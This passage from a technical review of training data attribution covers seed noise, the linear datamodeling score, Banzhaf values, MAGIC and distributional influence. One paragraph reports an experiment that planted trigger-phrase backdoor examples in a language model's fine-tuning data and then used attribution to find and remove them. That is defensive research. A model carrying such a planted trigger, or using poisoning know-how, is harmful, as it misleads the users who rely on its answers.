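Karthikeyan K and Søgaard compared the average scores from two separate sets of 20 models. For gradient cosine on the digits, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.996, exactly as the formula predicts. For leave-one-out retraining, it rose from 0.24 to 0.60, while the formula predicts 0.86. These correlations are averages over test images, and extra models help little for an image whose scores have almost no stable part. The correlation for the influence function stayed near zero, as did the correlation for leave-one-out retraining on the letters.

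Averaging scores over several models reduces their noise but keeps any error that the method makes in every run. It still often improves accuracy. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, found that the linear datamodeling score (LDS) rose as they averaged over more models. The LDS is the rank correlation, across random training subsets, between predicted outputs and the outputs of models retrained on those subsets.

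Averaging over 20 independent models takes a lot of computation and storage, because each model must be trained, stored and used to compute gradients for the training data. Deng and colleagues propose two ways to reduce this. One applies dropout to a trained network, which produces many variants without further training. TRAK had a higher LDS with five image classifiers and their dropout variants than with 25 independent classifiers. The other fine-tunes small add-ons to one network. For a music generator, one network with three add-ons did about as well as five independent networks and took 78% less training time.

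All the dropout variants of a network come from one training run, so some of the benefit of averaging must come from smoothing the scores within a single model rather than from cancelling differences between seeds.

### Which weighting best protects a ranking from noise?

One can choose a definition of value that is less sensitive to noise, instead of averaging scores after computing them. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) look for the least sensitive definition. Let U(S) be the performance of a model trained on a subset S. The marginal contribution of example i to S is U(S ∪ i) − U(S). A semivalue is a weighted average of these contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of S.

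Leave-one-out puts all the weight on one subset, the training data without the example being scored. The Shapley value gives each subset size the same total weight. The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight.

Suppose that, at every subset size, adding i improves performance by at least τ more on average than adding j. Noise changes the recorded performance of each subset, and its overall size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all 2ⁿ subsets. The safety margin is the size of the smallest noise that could reverse the order of any such pair. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues:

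| Weighting | Safety margin | With 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | τ | τ |
| Shapley | less than τ(n − 1) | about 13τ |
| Banzhaf | τ · 2^(n/2 − 1) | 512τ |

Noise does the most damage when it is concentrated on the subsets with the largest weights. If all the weights are equal, no subset is more vulnerable to noise than another.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values were each computed five times with different training seeds, using accuracy on held-out images to measure performance. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. A leave-one-out value compares just two models, so its low correlation is partly due to a lack of averaging. Shapley values also average over many subsets but weight them differently from Banzhaf values, which suggests that the weighting matters too.

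The theorem allows for any noise, even noise an adversary has designed to reverse the ranking. Training noise is not adversarial, and it may be larger for some subsets than for others. If so, weights that favour the less noisy subsets could do better than equal weights. Wang and Jia leave such cases to future work, noting that the noise is hard to analyse even for a linear regression with one variable. The theorem also leaves out sampling error. In practice, the values come from a random sample of subsets, because training on all 2ⁿ is infeasible.

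Weighting all subsets equally also changes the attribution target. Almost all subsets of a large dataset contain about half of it, so the Banzhaf value mostly measures what an example adds to a training set half the size. Wang and Jia tested how well seven kinds of value could find wrongly labelled examples in 13 datasets. Banzhaf was the best on six, but on a fraud-detection dataset it scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Shapley scored 0.65.

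## How does training noise distort the tests of attribution methods?

Training noise lowers attribution methods' test scores, so even a method that predicted every average effect perfectly would appear to make errors. The size of the drop depends on the model and on how many training runs researchers average. On one common image benchmark, a perfect method would score about 0.77 out of 1.

### The linear datamodeling score

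The standard test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK. The idea came from earlier work with random subsets. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained hundreds of thousands of networks on random subsets of an image dataset, then fitted a linear function that predicts a network's output from the list of images in its training set. The LDS measures whether influence scores can make such predictions without all that training. Park and colleagues compute it as follows:

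1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data, each containing half of the examples.
2. Train five models on each subset, with different seeds.
3. For a given query, average the measured output over the five models.
4. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it, with signs chosen so that a positive score means the example raises the output.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the 100 predictions and the 100 averages.

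They repeat steps 3 to 5 for 2,000 queries and report the mean correlation. They use the same 500 models for every query and attribution method. The correlation depends only on the ranking of the subsets, so the predictions can be on any scale.

### Why the test removes half the data

Testing single removals takes a lot of computation. For one benchmark of handwritten digits, Deng and colleagues supply 5,000 leave-one-out models for each of two types of classifier.

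Removing many examples also produces larger effects. If effects are additive, the standard deviation of outputs across models trained on random halves of n examples is √n/2 times that across models that each lack one example. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the standard deviation is 112 times as large and the variance 12,500 times. The variation between seeds probably changes far less.

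Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, computed the LDS of several methods with subsets of different sizes. The methods' ranking mostly stayed the same, but all of their scores fell sharply when each subset left out only one example.

### What a perfect method would score

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how much training noise lowers the LDS. Let F(S) be the expected output of a model trained on subset S, averaged over all possible seeds. The output of a single run r is this expected output plus noise:

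f(S, r) = F(S) + ε(S, r)

The noise has mean zero for every subset. Let σ_F² be the variance of F across subsets and σ_ε² the variance of the noise. Averaging over R seeds leaves σ_F² unchanged and divides σ_ε² by R, so the averaged output f̄ has variance σ_F² + σ_ε²/R.

Now let g(S) be the attribution method's prediction. The noise is unrelated to g, so the covariance of g with f̄ is the same as its covariance with F. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, and only the standard deviation of the output has changed. If ρ is the correlation between g and F, and λ = σ_ε²/σ_F² is the noise-to-signal ratio, then

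correlation of g with f̄ = ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904. Adding more subsets makes the estimate more precise, but it still settles on a value that is too low.

To measure λ, Vary and colleagues trained ResNet-9 image classifiers on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, with 40 seeds per half. They also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2), using 400 random halves of each dataset and 20 seeds per half. The table shows the median λ over queries and the correlation that a perfect method (ρ = 1) would get at that value.

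| Model and data | Median λ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

These correlations are only illustrative, because λ differs between queries and the LDS averages over all of them. The formula is for Pearson correlation, whereas the LDS uses rank correlation. For normally distributed data, a Pearson correlation of ρ corresponds to a rank correlation of (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2), so 0.77 becomes 0.75.

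On CIFAR-10, the seed accounts for more than three times as much variance as the choice of which half of the data to train on. The language models are much less noisy, probably because every run starts from the same pretrained weights, while the image classifiers start from random ones.

For single removals, λ would be far higher. If the signal variance on CIFAR-10 is 12,500 times smaller and the noise is the same, λ is about 43,000. Even with 100 seeds per removal, a perfect method would score about 0.05. So the sharp fall that Bae and colleagues saw is not evidence that the methods are worse at predicting the effects of single examples.

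Retraining would not score well on this test either. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues used it as a baseline for image generators in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024). They trained one extra model on each subset and used its output as the prediction. That output contains training noise too, so with the median λ for CIFAR-10 classifiers, its correlation with a five-seed average would be 0.48 × 0.77, or 0.37. An attribution method that scores 0.37 in that case predicts the average output as well as a fresh training run does.

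### Correcting for the noise

The noise lowers the correlation by a known factor, so one can estimate λ and correct for it. Vary and colleagues do this with at least two seeds per subset. They compute the variance between seeds within each subset and average it over the subsets to estimate σ_ε². They then subtract σ_ε²/R from the variance of the averaged outputs to estimate σ_F², which they use in the correlation.

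For example, suppose each subset is trained with two seeds, the noise variance is 3.43 per run, and the two-seed averages have a variance of 2.715. Averaging two seeds halves the noise variance to 1.715, which leaves a signal variance of 2.715 − 1.715 = 1. An observed correlation of 0.30 is then corrected to 0.30 × √2.715 = 0.49.

The correction lets researchers use their training runs for more subsets instead of more seeds. Without it, adding seeds reduces the attenuation but leaves fewer subsets for estimating the correlation. Vary and colleagues prove that with the best balance of seeds and subsets, the uncorrected error shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/3), where N is the total number of runs. With the correction, the error shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/2). At these rates, halving the error takes eight times as many runs without the correction and four times as many with it.

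In experiments, corrected results from two seeds per subset could reproduce the usual five-seed LDS, with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer training runs for the same accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the corrected two-seed results also came closer to the noise-free score than an average over 20 seeds did.

The correction works less well for very noisy queries. Subtracting a large noise estimate can leave a signal variance near zero or below it, which would make the corrected correlation far too large. To prevent this, Vary and colleagues keep the estimated signal variance at or above a quarter of the observed variance. With two seeds, some attenuation therefore remains for any query with λ above 6.

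Computing rank correlations on a limited number of subsets introduces a separate bias, also towards zero. For a true correlation of 0.4, the bias is about 0.004 with 100 subsets and 0.035 with ten, and averaging over thousands of queries does not reduce it. When Vary and colleagues removed this bias too, 32 subsets gave the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 96 had without the correction.

### Noise in the influence scores

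Influence scores also vary from one trained model to another, and some methods add more noise by using random projections or random samples. If c is the noise-to-signal ratio of the predictions and the scores are averages over E models, the correlation is divided by a further factor of about √(1 + c/E).

Whether to correct for this noise depends on the purpose of the test. Noise in the retrained outputs is a flaw in the test, not in the attribution method. But users of the method will face the errors that noise causes in the influence scores, and those who can analyse only one model need to know how well the method works with one.

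The formula is still useful for deciding how many models to average. Using the scores from two models, Vary and colleagues predicted the LDS of larger averages to within 0.008 on all three datasets, except with the version of TRAK that uses one model at a time. Its scores were so noisy on CIFAR-10 that they needed scores from five models.

### Comparing published results

Within one benchmark, attenuation mostly preserves the ranking of the methods, because it lowers all their correlations on a given query by the same factor. But this also shrinks the gaps between those correlations. With five seeds and a λ of 3.43, a true gap of 0.10 shrinks to 0.077, which is harder to distinguish from chance.

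Scores from different benchmarks are harder to compare because the number of seeds can differ. Bae and colleagues used 100 seeds per subset for small regression tasks, 20 for CIFAR-10, 10 for handwritten digits and 5 for language models. They used as many as they could run because they had noticed that several methods scored higher with more seeds. At the median λ for CIFAR-10, the same method would score 20% higher with 20 seeds than with 5.

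Published tests differ in more than the number of seeds. EK-FAC is an influence function that approximates the Hessian separately for each layer. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, *Bergson* reports an LDS of 0.257 for EK-FAC, while Vary and colleagues report 0.464. Going from one seed to five would raise 0.257 only to about 0.29. Vary and colleagues also averaged influence scores over ten models and trained on batches of 8 passages, compared with 64 for *Bergson*. In the same comparison, *Bergson* reports a score of 0.983 for MAGIC, but that score depends on keeping the seed fixed.

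### Tuning methods on a noisy test

An attribution method's settings can matter more than the choice of method. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, varied the settings of several methods and computed the LDS from 50 retrained models. Increasing the damping of one influence function from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled its score. The best settings also differed between datasets, so one can't simply copy them from an earlier paper.

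Researchers often choose a method's settings by the LDS itself. Park and colleagues did so for the threshold below which TRAK sets scores to zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues say that the developers of D-TRAK, a variant of TRAK for image generators, chose its formula because it raised the LDS, with no theoretical reason for it. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared results at the best damping and at a default value, TRAK and D-TRAK did noticeably worse without tuning, whereas their own method worked reasonably well with any sufficiently small damping.

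Choosing the setting with the best of several noisy scores exaggerates how good the chosen setting is. Suppose ten settings are equally good and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.015. The highest score will be about 0.023 too high on average. In practice the bias is usually smaller, because settings tested on the same retrained models share much of their error. Testing the chosen setting on newly trained models would remove this bias.

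A more practical difficulty is that most users can't tune on the LDS at all, since they can't retrain their model hundreds of times. Wang and colleagues offer a way to choose the damping without retraining. Let v be the gradient of the measured output for a query, and let F be the average, over training examples, of each loss gradient multiplied by its own transpose. F takes the place of the Hessian. For a damping value d, they compute

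t_k = vᵀ (F + dI)^(−k) F v for k = 1, 2 and 3

ξ(d) = t₂ / √(t₁ t₃)

The indicator ξ lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 when the damping is so large that the method treats all directions in weight space alike, and is low when a few nearly flat directions dominate the result. Wang and colleagues choose the damping for which ξ, averaged over a set of queries, is closest to 0.5.

They prove, under some technical assumptions, that a little damping improves a version of the LDS, but the value of 0.5 is a rule of thumb that worked in their experiments. In six setups, ranging from logistic regression to a music generator, it generally gave a much better LDS than no damping, and often one close to the best. The rule doesn't help with other choices, such as which checkpoint to analyse, and most of the methods were sensitive to those too.

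### What a high score can miss

The LDS measures how well a method predicts the average effects of random subsets, and a method can do this well while being badly wrong about a particular example. On CIFAR-10, each prediction is the sum of 25,000 influence scores. Suppose a method is perfect except that it gives a score of zero to one image whose effect is 22 times the typical size. That image accounts for about 1% of the variance between subsets, so the method's correlation falls only from 1 to 0.995, even though the missed image may be the one the user is looking for.

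A more direct test is to remove the examples that a method ranks highest and retrain. Bae and colleagues did this for 100 test images that their models had classified correctly, and counted how many the retrained models misclassified on average over three seeds. On CIFAR-10, their own method, SOURCE, outperformed its competitors on this test, although it did not have the highest LDS.

The LDS also compares only ranks, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted changes have the right size or direction. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained image generators without random halves of the data, the loss on a generated image nearly always rose. Their influence function predicted a fall about as often as a rise, and it tended to overestimate the size of the change. An error that is the same in every prediction for a query doesn't affect the LDS, but it matters in a copyright dispute, where the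 question may be whether removing an artist's work would have made a particular image less likely.

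## Should attribution explain one trained model or the average of many?

Attribution should explain one trained model when someone is investigating an error in that model and needs to know how it would have differed without an example, but choosing data for future training requires the average effect over seeds. These effects can be very different. Methods that hold the seed fixed predict the effects of small removals almost perfectly in some settings, but in one recent test on language models, the ranking of examples for one training run was nearly useless for another. Influence functions estimate a third quantity, a small change to weights that are already trained.

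### Splitting the prediction error

The output of run r on training set S is again f(S, r) = F(S) + ε(S, r), the average over seeds plus training noise. If an attribution method predicts g(S), its average squared error over seeds is

average of (g(S) − f(S, r))² = (g(S) − F(S))² + average of ε(S, r)²

The cross term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. Ilyas and Engstrom call the two parts reducible and irreducible error. A better choice of g can shrink only the reducible part.

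Suppose a model's loss on a query has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. A method that predicts the average loss perfectly has a mean squared error of 0.0025 on individual models, and one that is always off from the average by 0.02 has 0.0029. Removing the 0.02 error lowers the mean squared error by only 14%.

Ilyas and Engstrom conclude that ordinary attribution can describe a training procedure but not a specific model. They propose single-model attribution, which fixes the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice, so that only the data change. The irreducible error is then zero, so perfect prediction is possible in principle.

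Fixing the seed doesn't make the noise disappear, however. When the training set changes from S to S′, the output of run r changes by

[F(S′) − F(S)] + [ε(S′, r) − ε(S, r)]

The first bracket is the average effect of the change, and the second is specific to the run. Any noise that is the same with and without the example cancels out, but the rest now counts as an effect of the data. Jordan found that in long training, changing one initial weight by 0.1% altered predictions about as much as changing the seed, so the remaining noise could be much larger than the average effect.

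### How MAGIC works

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method for single-model attribution, gives each training example i a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss whenever it appears in a batch. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, and a weight of 0 removes the example. With the random choices fixed, the measured output f is a function of these weights. MAGIC computes the exact derivative of f with respect to each of them by working backwards through the run:

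1. Compute how the output would respond to a small change in the final state of training, which includes the model's weights and any running averages that the optimiser keeps.
2. Go back one step, and compute how the weight of each example in that batch affects the output through that step.
3. Compute how the output would respond to a small change in the state before the step.
4. Repeat until the start of the run, and add up each example's contributions from all the batches that included it.

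A linear extrapolation then predicts the output for any other set of weights:

f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σ (wᵢ − 1) ∂f/∂wᵢ

To predict the output after removing a group, one subtracts the derivatives of the group's members from the original output. MAGIC is a form of unrolled differentiation that computes the derivative exactly, whereas earlier versions approximated it.

Suppose the model is a single number θ that starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the next data point. The data are 6 and then 2, and their weights a and b scale the two steps. After the first step θ is 3a, and after the second it is 3a + b − 1.5ab. With both weights at 1, the final value is 2.5, and the derivatives are 1.5 for a and −0.5 for b. MAGIC would correctly predict a final value of 1 without the 6 and 3 without the 2. For removing both points it would predict 1.5, although the true value is 0, because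 a linear formula can't represent the product ab.

### Tests, cost and smoothness

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets containing 1% of the training data, retrained with the same random choices, and compared the predicted and actual losses. For a ResNet-9 image classifier on CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best existing method. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss well. Its predictions became less accurate as they increased the share of data removed, up to 20%.

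The comparison favors MAGIC because the existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, were not designed to predict the part of an effect that is specific to one run. If that part were large, even a perfect prediction of the average effects would score badly. The Gemma result also comes from training a small set of added weights on a finished model, so it provides little evidence about pretraining. Like any LDS, these figures are only an indirect test of the scores of single examples.

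For each query, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One query on CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But their running time barely grows with the number of queries, so MAGIC stops being faster somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses this limit by treating the scores for many queries as one matrix to recover, with a row for each query.

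MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the change in the output. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, so engineers have to modify them. For the language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant to the optimiser's formula to keep the derivatives from becoming too large. Another workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the examples used in those steps receive no attribution.

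### Long training runs

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. The training data were half web text and half synthetic problems. MAGIC scored each block of 512 tokens, where each token was a single byte of text or a single digit.

For a model with 86 million parameters and 30,518 training steps, the derivative that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. At that rate, it takes about 18,000 to 22,000 steps to grow by a factor of 10³⁸, which is close to the largest number standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the derivative gave finite scores, but their LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. With 12 subsets per seed, neither is distinguishable from chance.

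Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues trained a 152-million-parameter model for 100 more steps from saved checkpoints and attributed only those steps. In four such windows, the median LDS ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. For the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, the LDS was 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. An exact derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, and over a long run it can poorly predict the effect of reducing that weight to zero.

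Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found a similar pattern with an approximate method. The method's errors grew with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and with the number of steps remaining. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the method's estimates and the results of retraining fell from 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 to 0.21 at 0.001.

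Much of the error in earlier methods came from formulas that assume plain gradient descent. Most engineers train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients. When Deng and colleagues accounted for AdamW, the correlation for GPT-2 rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate.

### If another seed reverses the effect

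Suppose removing a news item changes the probability of an answer by −0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. If the effects are normally distributed, the probability falls in 58% of runs and rises in 42%. A perfect single-model method might give a rise of 0.06 for the run that produced the deployed model. That rise depends on both the data and the seed, so it would be wrong to infer from it that the news item generally makes the answer less likely.

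Lee and colleagues found that the effects of individual blocks depend heavily on the training run. Rankings from runs with different seeds had correlations of 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Changing only the batch size, the optimiser or its damping also produced nearly unrelated rankings. Errors in the scores probably don't explain this, because many of the scores predicted the results of retraining well within their own run. However, the share of each type of data among the most influential blocks was similar across runs.

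A fixed-seed effect is useful for finding out why a deployed model made an error, or how that model would have differed without a certain document. But it is a poor basis for choosing the next model's training data. Paying contributors according to one run would also make their pay depend partly on chance, since a different seed might have rewarded different people.

Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging perfect single-model predictions over many seeds gives perfect predictions of the average. Single-model predictions can't be recovered from the average, because many different sets of individual effects have the same average.

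This averaging may take a lot of computation. If the effects of examples in two runs have a correlation of 0.05, it takes about 81 seeds for the averaged effects to reach a correlation of 0.9 with the true average effects. If each seed requires three to five times the computation of training, each query requires as much computation as about 240 to 400 training runs.

### What is "the same data order" without the example?

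Removing a training example requires a new data order, and there are several ways to define it. MAGIC leaves the example in its batch with a weight of 0, so every other example stays in place. Moving the later examples up to fill the gap would instead change all the following batches. Shuffling the smaller dataset with the original seed may produce an entirely different order.

Even when the batches stay fixed, removing one example from a batch of eight leaves seven losses, and a training procedure that averages the loss can divide their sum by eight or by seven. Dividing by seven gives each remaining example 14% more weight, so their effects mix with the effect of the removal. If augmentation uses one stream of random numbers for all the examples, removing one may also change the random alterations of every example after it.

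Setting a document's weight to zero while keeping the batches fixed is the cleanest choice because it changes as little as possible. But it doesn't describe what would have happened if nobody had collected the document, because the engineers would then have shuffled a different dataset and obtained a different order. For that question, the average over orders seems the better target.

### Early and late examples

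In the two-point example above, the model trains on the 6 and then the 2, and removing the 6 lowers the final value from 2.5 to 1. If the model trains on the 2 first, it ends at 3.5, and removing the 6 lowers that to 1. The effect grows from −1.5 to −2.5 because no step after the 6 lowers the value again.

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) studies this dependence with a target called trajectory-specific leave-one-out, which drops an example from one training step and keeps every later batch the same. MAGIC removes an example from every pass through the data, so the two targets are the same only when each example appears once.

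For plain gradient descent, the effect of dropping example z at step t on the loss for a query q is approximately

ηₜ ∇L(q, θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1} H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1} H_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θₜ)

Here T is the number of steps, θₜ are the weights before step t, ηₜ is the learning rate, and Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. The factors in brackets multiply the change in the weights at each later step, shrinking it in directions where the loss curves upwards and growing it where the loss curves downwards. If the change shrinks by 1% per step, 37% of it is left after 100 steps and 0.7% after 500.

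This also explains why similar examples reduce one another's influence. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text on quantum computing. If the model later trains on many more texts on the subject, it learns much the same thing from them, and the early text has little effect on the final model.

They trained Pythia-410M, a small open language model, on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection, and scored the batches. Average influence was very briefly high at the start, then low for a long stretch, and rose gradually towards the end. The shrinking factors can explain the rise but not the peak at the start.

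In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues selected better training batches for only part of the run. Selecting during the first 4% or less of the run gave about half the benefit of selecting throughout. Selecting during both the early and late periods, which together made up less than half the run, gave about the same benefit as selecting throughout. They used a simpler selection rule based on gradient similarity, so the experiment supports the importance of timing but doesn't test the individual influence scores.

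The classical influence function uses only the final weights, so it gives identical examples the same score no matter when they appeared in training.

### A small change near the trained weights

Bae and colleagues explain the mismatch between influence functions and retraining by starting with retraining from scratch and changing one thing at a time until they arrive at the influence function:

| Change | Name of the resulting difference |
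|---|---|
| Start from the trained weights | Warm-start gap |
| Add a penalty for moving far from those weights | Proximity gap |
| Keep the model's existing predictions instead of fitting the labels | Non-convergence gap |
| Replace the result with a linear approximation | Linearisation error |
| Solve the linear equations approximately | Solver error |

They call changes that alter the question "gaps" and changes that make the answer less accurate "errors". The non-convergence gap was the largest in a small transformer language model, which they stopped training early to avoid overfitting.

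Making the three changes called gaps gives the proximal Bregman response function, the target that influence scores matched well in their experiments. Let θₛ be the trained weights, which need not be at a minimum. The function gives the weights

θ(ε) = the minimiser of (1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

The middle term raises the loss on z, and ε = 1/n corresponds to removing it. The last term keeps the weights close to their trained values, and λ is the damping. The first term, an average of Bregman divergences, discourages changes to the model's predictions on the training data. If y is the new prediction for example i, yₛ is the old one, and ℓᵢ is the loss as a function of the prediction, then

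Dᵢ = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yₛ) − ℓᵢ′(yₛ)(y − yₛ)

For the squared error ½(y − t)², where t is the label, this simplifies to ½(y − yₛ)². The label cancels, so unlike further training, minimizing the first term does not make the model fit its training data better.

Starting retraining from the trained weights does not by itself make the results match influence scores. For a 20-layer network on handwritten digits, influence scores correlated at 0.09 with retraining from scratch, 0.02 with retraining from the trained weights and 0.81 with the new target.

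One could object that Bae and colleagues chose a target to fit the method. They argue that common uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't require the exact result of retraining. That is reasonable for finding suspicious examples, since a person can then check them.

The target also depends on the damping, λ. If a model learns the mean of three numbers: 1, 2 and 6, it learns 3, and retraining without the 6 gives 1.5. The function also gives 1.5 if λ = 0, but it gives 2.4 if λ = 1. Two people who use different damping can therefore get different results even if neither makes an error.

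### Different targets give different rankings

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that many disagreements between attribution methods arise in this way. They define a target by three choices: the output to measure, the change to make to the example, and the training process that follows the change.

They tested this on small pictures of clothing with logistic regression, which has a unique best solution, so the seed can't explain any disagreement. They also used a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of examples that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

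| Targets compared | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or the raw score of the query's class | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Loss or that score's lead over the strongest rival | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| One training step on the example or five | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| One training step or re-optimisation | 0.04 | 0.06 |

A τ of 0.04 means that the rankings agree on the order of 52% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. One training step moves the weights along the example's gradient. Re-optimisation also lets the other training examples counteract that change, an effect represented by the inverse Hessian in the influence function. Li and colleagues calculated this effect with a damped inverse Hessian instead of re-optimising, so some of the disagreement may come from the approximation. The two rankings agree better at the top, where they shared 38% of their top 5% for logistic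 regression and 28% for the network, compared with 5% expected by chance.

The choice of measured output affects which training examples attribution finds. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, including 500 in which they had planted a wrong answer paired with a trigger phrase in a certain context. They then used TracIn to look for the planted examples, which made up 50% of the top 500 when they measured the loss on the whole response. Measuring the raw score of the answer itself raised this to 84%, and removing those 500 examples and retraining cut the trigger's success rate from 81% to 5%.

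### When the removal changes the later data

All the targets so far assume that the rest of the data stays the same. That assumption fails when a model generates its own training data, as in reinforcement learning, where it learns from the rewards its actions receive. Rege calls the effect "replay" when the later data is held fixed and "intervention" when the changed learner collects new data.

Suppose a model trained on an early example z will next collect either good data, which lead to a final score of 0.9, or bad data, which lead to 0.5. Including z raises the probability of good data from 0.5 to 0.8, but directly lowers the final score by 0.02 in either case. Replaying training without z on the same later data raises the score by 0.02, which makes z look slightly harmful. But z is very useful, because if the model is trained without it and collects new data, the expected score falls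 from 0.82 to 0.72.

Rege proves that, for small changes in an example's weight, the effect under intervention equals the average replay effect plus a correction. The correction is the sum, over all possible futures, of the change in each future's probability times the final score it leads to. Replaying recorded data can't supply this correction in general, even if the replays show how the changed learner would respond to every possible future, because they don't show how the probabilities of those futures would change.

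We can calculate the correction from recorded data if the learner affects the future only through its actions and the probabilities of those actions are known. To do this, we weight each recorded future by the probability that the changed learner would have taken the same actions, divided by the probability that the original learner would have taken them. This works only if the original learner had some chance of taking every action that the changed learner might take.

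In Rege's two-action example, the gap between replay and intervention shrinks in proportion to the square of the learning rate, as long as neither action becomes almost certain. Under that condition, replay approximates intervention well when the learning rate is small.

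## What changes when the target is a distribution over trained models?

When the target is a distribution over trained models, a training example can matter even if removing it leaves the average output unchanged, because removing it may make the output vary more between training runs. The ranking of examples depends on which feature of the distribution one cares about. Influence functions can predict some of these shifts, but not those that occur because removing an example makes training reach a different solution more often.

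### Comparing two distributions of outputs

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec and colleagues start from the fact that a dataset determines a probability distribution over models, and each training run draws one model from it. Any measured output therefore has a distribution too. The distributional influence of an example is the difference between the output distributions with and without that example in the training data.

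There are several ways to measure how removing a training example changes the distribution of a model's outputs. Let X be the output of a random training run on all the data, and Y the output of a random run without the example. Mean influence is E(X) − E(Y), which can be estimated by averaging over seeds. Variance influence is Var(Y) − Var(X). Wasserstein influence is a distance between the two whole distributions. To compute it for two equally large sets of outputs, one sorts both sets, pairs the values in order, and takes the root mean square of the differences within pairs.

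Suppose four training runs on all the data give outputs of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and removing example A or example B changes them as follows:

| Removed | Outputs | Mean | Variance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| B | −1, 3, 7, 11 | 5 | 20 | 2.2 |

A is the more influential example by the mean, and B by the other two measures.

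Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar disagreement in an artificial regression task, where models learned to predict one number from another. Removing training point 30 moved the average prediction at a test input the most. Removing point 31 moved the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs, so point 31 had the largest Wasserstein influence. Someone who only averaged over seeds would overlook it. A point can have this effect if it is the only one that constrains the curve in some region, because without it different runs fit different curves there.

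They also looked for such examples among the MNIST digits. They used influence functions on a small network to pick training images whose removal should make an output vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes. The same method picked different images for changing the output's mean.

To see how much the measures disagree in general, Mlodozeniec and colleagues drew 20 random subsets of a dataset, each missing 10% of the examples, and trained 50 networks on each. They used each measure to rank the subsets by how much the missing data had changed the output. They compared the rankings by their overlap at the top and by the footrule distance, the total number of places that items must move to turn one ranking into the other. The footrule distance between two random rankings of 20 items averages 133.

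| Comparison | Concrete strength | MNIST | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and Wasserstein, footrule distance | 27 | 32 | 133 |
| Mean and variance, footrule distance | 130 | 106 | 133 |
| Mean and Wasserstein, shared top 10% | 47% | 54% | 10% |
| Mean and variance, shared top 10% | 8% | 11% | 10% |

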